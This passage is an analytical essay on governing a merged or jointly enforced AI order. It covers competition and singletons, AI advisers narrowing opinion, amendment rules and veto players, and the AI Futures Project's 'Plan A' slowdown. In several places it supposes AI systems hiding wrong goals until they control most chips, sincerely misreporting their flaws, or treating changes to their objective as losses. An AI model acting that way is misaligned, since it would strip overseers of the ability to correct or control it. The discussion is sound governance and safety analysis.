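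Peaceful competition can have the same effect. Suppose two societies start equally rich. One works constantly and grows by 3% a year, while the other takes time for music and festivals and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the second has less than 1% of their combined wealth.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) takes this worry much further. He imagined uploads, human minds that run as software, competing in an economy where anyone can be copied. In one scenario, they replace parts of their own minds with more efficient standard modules until nothing conscious is left. In another, copies that only work displace those that still spend time on friendship, art and play. He thought people enjoy these activities partly because skill at them once showed others a person's health and talent, and easier ways to show those qualities might make the activities useless. A single state could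 support everyone else by taxing the copies that only work, but states that didn't would then outcompete it, so Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control the direction of this evolution.

Millidge took the same fear from another of Alexander's essays and argued against most of it. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in an ocean with few distinct habitats, yet there are a great many species. One reason is that energy used for one ability isn't available for another, so no species can be best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection: when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. The example of the two societies leaves this out. As the hard-working society grew, its rivals would gain more from finding its weak points or combining against it.

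Millidge argued that competition produced much of what people value in one another. Groups whose members help each other defeat groups whose members don't, so kindness and friendship spread, along with anger at cheats. Competition favors these traits most when no one is much stronger than everyone else and the same parties meet repeatedly. A singleton would remove the first condition because it would be far stronger than anyone else. Millidge thought it possible that AI systems would keep joining a growing super-mind until only one was left, and he saw no way to reverse that.

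Several commenters on the published talk were unconvinced. One said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another wrote that a system which cooperates because it benefits from doing so will betray its partners as soon as the benefit ends, and that this isn't friendship. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

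Millidge also expected a super-mind to need values with broad appeal, because a mind that cares nothing for paperclips wouldn't join one devoted to them. A commenter replied that a mind that wants staples might join if the super-mind agreed to care 1% about staples. But with weights that unequal, the merged mind could easily make no staples at all. The need to attract members is therefore less of a protection than Millidge hoped.

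The plankton show that competition can sustain variety, but it may not sustain the kinds of variety people care about. A monastery, for example, survives because its neighbours tolerate it or somebody protects it, not because it outcompetes them. A joint enforcer can offer that protection better than either open rivalry or a fusion. If each party's territory is secure, a society that prefers festivals to growth can stay poor without being conquered, and no successor has to decide how much its festivals are worth. But the same security would protect a society that persecutes its members, so a right to leave would be very important.

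### One adviser for everyone

Ways of life could also become more alike without force or competition, if everyone took advice from the same AI system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Developers train a language model on what people write. People then ask the model for its opinion and treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they and others already thought. Their new opinions go into the next round of training.

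The researchers first modelled this mathematically. A group of users and one AI all try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes a new measurement at every step, sees the AI's estimate and combines the two. The AI forms its estimate from what the users believe. If N is the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, the group ends up certain of a wrong answer whenever

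(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows on each trip from the users to the AI and back. If it is above 1, old opinions gain weight exponentially while new measurements add weight only at a steady rate, so the group never corrects its early errors. With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to exceed 1, where a trust of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues add that people usually trust each member of a large group less, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition.

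They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a controversial topic taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" whose only information was a summary of their own opinions. On all four topics, the opinions gathered near one extreme. This may reflect how language models respond to being told to trust an authority more than how people behave.

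The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, variety turned downward at all three switches they could study, though their other measures gave unclear results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

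Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. The models are now several generations old. The measure also records the topics people raise with a chatbot, which may change while their beliefs stay the same. Randomised experiments in which some users receive altered answers would be a better test.

If the effect is real, a merged order could suffer from it even with complete freedom of speech, because people would have fewer different things to say. The worst case would be a fusion that also served as everyone's adviser. An enforcer doesn't need to advise anyone, so the parties could forbid it from doing so and let people consult many other systems. Separate systems would not prevent the feedback, since it can occur in a group of any size. But two populations with separate advisers would probably settle on different mistakes, and someone who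 moved between them could notice the contradiction.

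## Amending the bargain later

Noticing a mistake helps only if somebody can correct it. A merger solves the commitment problem because neither side can go back on it, but this also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, for example, nobody can retrain Consensus-1, so the parties couldn't fix an error in their secret treaty even if they agreed on how.

Rivals can trust a bargain that allows amendments, as long as each side knows the other can't change it alone. An enforcer that accepted amendments only when both sides approved would give them that assurance and still leave room for correction.

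If amendments require both sides' approval, each side has a reason to manipulate the other. Even if A can't break the treaty, it can try to win B's approval for a change by bribing B's officials, helping a friendly faction to power, or persuading B's public with better AI systems. An unamendable treaty removes this incentive, but it also makes every mistake in the original terms permanent.

### One owner or two

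A merger could be harder to correct than a takeover. If A wins a war and imposes a policy that turns out to be harmful, A's government can repeal it immediately, without anyone else's consent. After a merger, A may need B's consent.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or group whose consent is needed to change the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory, change is generally harder when there are more veto players and when their positions are further apart.

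Suppose an enforcer limits each party to 50 units of new computing power a year. A's ideal limit is 40 and B's is 60, and each dislikes a limit more the further it is from its ideal. Any change would make one of them worse off, so the limit stays at 50. Then new research suggests that 20 would be much safer. A is convinced and now wants 20, while B is half convinced and wants 45. B now prefers any limit between 40 and 50 to the current one, but it would reject a limit below 40 because that is further from 45 than 50 is. The parties can therefore lower the limit to just above 40 at best, whereas A could have set it at 20 if it had conquered B.

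A third veto player that was content with 50 would block even this small change. One that wanted 30 would make no difference, because it would accept anything B accepts. How far apart the players' preferences are can therefore matter more than how many players there are, and powers that built their AI systems to defeat each other probably want very different things.

The example assumes that A drew the right conclusion from the research. If A was wrong, B's veto prevented a mistake that a conqueror would have made. The advantage of a takeover also depends on who took over, because a human government may change its mind, but an AI system with fixed goals of its own probably won't.

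Defenders of mergers can reply that the parties can always amend what both want changed. This is true of a fault that endangers both, such as an error in the enforcer's software, but not of a mistake that benefits one side. If the engineers misread the agreement and gave B a resource meant for A, B may prefer not to correct the error.

The parties may also haggle over a repair that would help both. Suppose A loses 10 units a year to a flaw and B loses 1. B could refuse to approve the repair unless A gave it 5 units a year, and B can hold out because it loses only a tenth as much as A from each year of delay.

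After rival systems fuse, only the successor is left to consent to amendments, and almost any change to its objective looks like a loss by the standard of that objective. Its builders would have to make it willing to accept amendments from someone else, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a system more capable than its overseers.

### Evidence from constitutions

The founders of a state also try to bind their successors without trapping them. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted only about nineteen years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed or included more groups. Ease of amendment probably helps because people who can't amend a constitution replace it.

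The United States did this in its first years. The Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, required all thirteen states to approve any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to collect a 5% duty on imports, and Rhode Island's refusal helped defeat the proposal. The men who drafted a new constitution in 1787 wrote that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it. The Articles didn't allow this, but nobody could enforce them.

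Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, and has done so more than sixty times. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The drafters remembered 1933, when the German parliament used a two-thirds majority to hand its lawmaking power to Hitler's government. Even so, under Article 146 the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt another constitution. A merger could copy this arrangement by fixing a few protections and leaving the rest open to amendment.

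Researchers disagree about how much the formal amendment rule matters. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) disputes recent studies that found no effect, blaming badly chosen variables and methods, and offers a new index of rigidity for 94 democracies. Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, points out that some countries with a high formal bar amend their constitutions regularly, while some with a low bar seldom do. Mussel explains this partly by the way the party system and the decision rule together determine the actual number of veto players. In a merger, a rule requiring both governments' consent would be little obstacle if allied parties ran both, and might block every amendment if the governments were hostile to each other.

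Countries also get rid of vetoes. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutions with veto power, such as upper houses of parliament, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. They found that a country is more likely to weaken or abolish a highly restrictive veto body when that body's political make-up doesn't consistently match that of the institution it can block.

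All these ways out of a rigid constitution depend on people. Judges can reinterpret a clause, and officials can ignore it. Article 79(3) itself works because judges will strike down a forbidden amendment and the government will obey them. A machine that controlled the chips and weapons would not need anyone's cooperation.

The nineteen-year figure is therefore a poor forecast for a merged order. Flexibility might not help such an order last. Rigid constitutions may end early because people discard them, but people couldn't discard a rigid enforcer, so it could survive with all its mistakes. The founders of a merged order would therefore lack the selfish reason that founders of an ordinary state have to allow amendments, which is that later generations may otherwise throw out their whole work.

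### Five keys

Suppose an enforcer accepts an amendment only when enough of five key-holders approve it. Each judges independently, backing a needed correction with a probability of 0.8 and a harmful change with a probability of 0.2. If all five must agree, a needed correction passes about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and a harmful change about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). For comparison, the table includes a conqueror and a pair of rulers who have the same judgment as the key-holders.

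| Who must approve | Needed correction passes | Harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One conqueror | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two rulers | 64% | 4% |
| All five key-holders | 33% | 0.03% |
| Any four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 6% |

On these numbers, a merger that requires both rulers' consent to any change is harder to correct than a takeover, but one-fifth as likely to adopt a harmful change. A merger that requires the consent of three of five key-holders is both easier to correct than a takeover and less likely to adopt a harmful change. So a merger can be easier to correct than a takeover only if its founders give up their individual vetoes.

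The founders may not want to let a simple majority of key-holders amend the bargain. If A and B each appoint two key-holders and those four choose the fifth, A could rewrite the bargain by winning over the fifth. B could insist that every majority include someone from each side. This would do little harm if everyone still judged independently, since needed corrections would pass 90% of the time and harmful changes 5%. But when an amendment would move resources from B to A, B's appointees will probably vote together, which would restore B's veto.

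The right threshold also depends on how much damage a change could do. A bad limit on computing power can be corrected later, but a change that abolished the amendment rule would be final. The founders could require unanimity to amend the rule itself and a majority for everything else, though someone would then have to decide which category each proposal belonged in.

Repeated votes would make unanimity look better if each year's vote were independent of the last. A needed correction put to the key-holders every year would have an 86% chance of passing within five years, even under unanimity, while a harmful change proposed every year for a century would have only about a 3% chance. Under the three-of-five rule, the harmful change would probably pass within twelve years. But someone who refuses one year will usually refuse the next for the same reason, and some mistakes need to be corrected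 before another vote can be held.

None of this holds if all five key-holders get their information from one AI system. If they simply vote as it advises, their five votes amount to one, and needed corrections pass 80% of the time and harmful changes 20% under every rule. Unanimity then no longer protects anyone, because a harmful change is more than 600 times as likely to pass as when the key-holders judge independently. Even if they followed the AI on only one proposal in ten, a harmful change would pass under unanimity about 2% of the time, still more than sixty times as often as with independent judgment.

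The problem would be even worse if the merged system were itself the adviser. A system with a flawed objective might sincerely report that nothing was wrong, making key-holders less likely to approve the corrections it most needed. Key-holders therefore need advisers from different developers and their own access to the system's records. This would help, but systems trained on similar text by similar methods may make the same mistakes.

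### Leaving room for correction

The founders could make fewer mistakes by giving the enforcer less to do. An enforcer that only prevents attacks across a border can't make mistakes about anyone's education or religion. But if a danger arises that the founders didn't foresee, a narrow enforcer will do nothing about it. Somebody will then propose to widen its task, which requires an amendment.

An expiry date would end the bargain without anyone's permission. Thomas Jefferson suggested something like this to James Madison in 1789. He used mortality tables to estimate how long a generation stays in the majority, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years. Madison replied that each lapse would bring violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old property rights and people who wanted new ones.

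Rival AI powers would have the same problem. Suppose their agreement ends in year 20, and in its last year each side can spend 10 units on preparations that would win it an extra 2 units a year afterwards. Those gains add up to 40 units over the next 20 years, so each side prepares regardless of what the other does. If both prepare, the gains cancel out and each has wasted 10 units. A side that expects to be weaker by year 20 also has reason to start a fight before then, if it can evade the enforcer.

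The parties could let the terms expire while the enforcer kept enforcing the peace, but they would still have to decide which terms apply until they agree on new ones. If the old terms continue, whoever benefits from them has no reason to negotiate.

The rivals could merge gradually instead of planning for an end. They might begin with shared inspections, then let a joint system run on 10% of their chips, and hand over more only if it behaved well. A mistake found at 10% would be easy to fix. But a system with the wrong goals might hide them until it had most of the chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes this danger for AI in general in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A party that is gaining strength could also demand better terms at every stage.

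The founders could admit outsiders later, which would correct the injustice of leaving them out and might improve the order's judgment. With eleven independent key-holders instead of five, a simple majority would pass 99% of needed corrections and 1% of harmful changes, while a unanimity rule would pass only 9% of needed corrections. New members therefore help only if the founders accept majority rule, and each new member reduces every founder's influence. If the founders could refuse any applicant, they would probably admit only their friends.

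A merged system might need fewer amendments if its objective allowed for people changing their minds. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes as long as it needs to work out what future it wants. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of society from which people could reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. The system could aim for such a state by keeping the peace, avoiding irreversible steps, and acting on what people came to believe after long and free discussion.

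Rivals might find this surprisingly easy to sign, because if A and B are each sure that honest discussion would prove them right, each expects to gain from it. But as with the bet on the colour of the cake, whoever loses the argument may want to leave the agreement. The system also needs a definition of free discussion. If B's schools forbid criticism of B's religion, somebody has to decide whether the opinions of B's people result from reflection or from censorship. An AI system that made this decision and also advised people during the discussion could steer it towards almost any conclusion.

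Bostrom's moral parliament is a more concrete procedure. He proposed it in 2009 as a way to act under moral uncertainty. Each ethical view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. They act as if a motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, although the majority actually wins. A bloc with 60% of the seats therefore has reason to compromise with the other 40%. This would help a party like the thumbtack AI, which could get nothing from a weighted sum.

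A merged system could run such a parliament internally and move seats from one view to another as people learned more. But rivals would probably allocate the first seats by bargaining power, not by how plausible each view was. B might then regard any later loss of seats as a breach of the bargain. If the parties fixed the seats permanently to prevent this, the parliament could still find compromises but could not correct the weight it gave to each view.

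### A slowdown in place of a merger

The AI Futures Project has since described a plan that tries to keep rivals separate for as long as possible. In its "Plan A" scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China act decisively together to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, the project's announcement of the plan, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret, according to Axios' *First look*.

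Kokotajlo lists four principles: the parties forbid AI systems from rapidly accelerating AI research, developers publish how they train their models, several companies and countries may catch up with the leaders, and progress stays reversible. As 80,000 Hours explains, each country regulates its own companies while the others check what those companies are doing, so there is no global regulator.

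Keeping the deal reversible requires special measures because chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. The plan would let each side destroy the chips the other has added. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking anyone's homeland. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. A party that regretted the deal could leave, but it would lose most of what it had built since signing.

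This arrangement is much easier to undo than a merger, but it is also less settled because it has no common authority. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical blog post, objects that the plan explains in detail how the two countries could ruin each other but hardly says how they would settle a dispute before that point. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to learn on the job. Regulators in China think it is safe and those in the United States don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival unless there were better rules for resolving disagreements.

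One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and would gladly adopt a better structure. He argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if the governments had to improvise in each case. That may be true, but it leaves Plan A without a proper amendment rule. Governments can change any limit by agreement, and how they reach agreement depends on their bargaining power.

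Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would keep countries from breaking the deal. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that cheated might win before anyone could respond.

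Nuclear deterrence is a discouraging comparison. The United States doesn't launch its missiles because Russia would then launch its own. China might likewise hold back from destroying American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's. For an attack to be effective, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and would lose its own in return. China might even fall further behind, because both countries would be left with the chips they had stored from before the deal. Forethought calculates that China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth.

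Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but an automatic system that punishes either country for breaking the treaty is close to a joint enforcer. The two countries would again have to decide who could change its instructions, and a false alarm could destroy most of their economies.

The order in which the parties take risks also affects what they can correct later. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, the parties could switch to building more chips, whereas switching the other way would mean destroying valuable chips and factories. But software advances may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read, and such advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

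A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and dismantle the advanced chip industry. Rebuilding it might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed deal. The commenter expects agencies to struggle to regulate algorithms, because an agency of 200 people could take months to notice a dangerous technique that other companies had already copied. One of the plan's authors agreed that dismantling might be as good or better, but worried that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much greater advantage in a world with few others.

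Reversible agreements can also be too easy to change when the parties agree and the harm falls on others. Plan A protects privacy for some uses of AI by having companies keep no record of what customers ask. The critical post points out that the inspection equipment would make it technically trivial for governments to read nearly everything that passes through AI systems, and that the privacy rules aren't backed by mutual threat. A commenter asked why China would choose this plan over the same plan without privacy. If both governments wanted to spy on their own citizens, they could drop the rule without breaking their bargain with each other. The author replied that the alternatives would be worse for surveillance, partly because Plan A gives the public more insight into how companies train AI and how governments regulate it.

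Whether the two governments would sign is also uncertain. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts Beijing by letting Chinese firms catch up, which is the concession Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Those who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

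Staying in this arrangement indefinitely would also be risky for the parties. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives several reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of the world's chips, enough for a secret project to become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually make such projects easier to hide.

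The scenario ends with a step that resembles a merger. Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AI systems are trustworthy, they give those systems control over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders still set everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Different countries may give their systems different values, and the systems bargain with one another over any conflicts. If the systems also enforced these bargains together, they would form a merged order, though people would have spent a decade preparing for it and could have called it off at any time before the handover. After the handover, people could take back control only if the AI systems agreed, so they would need to settle the rule for amending the arrangement beforehand.
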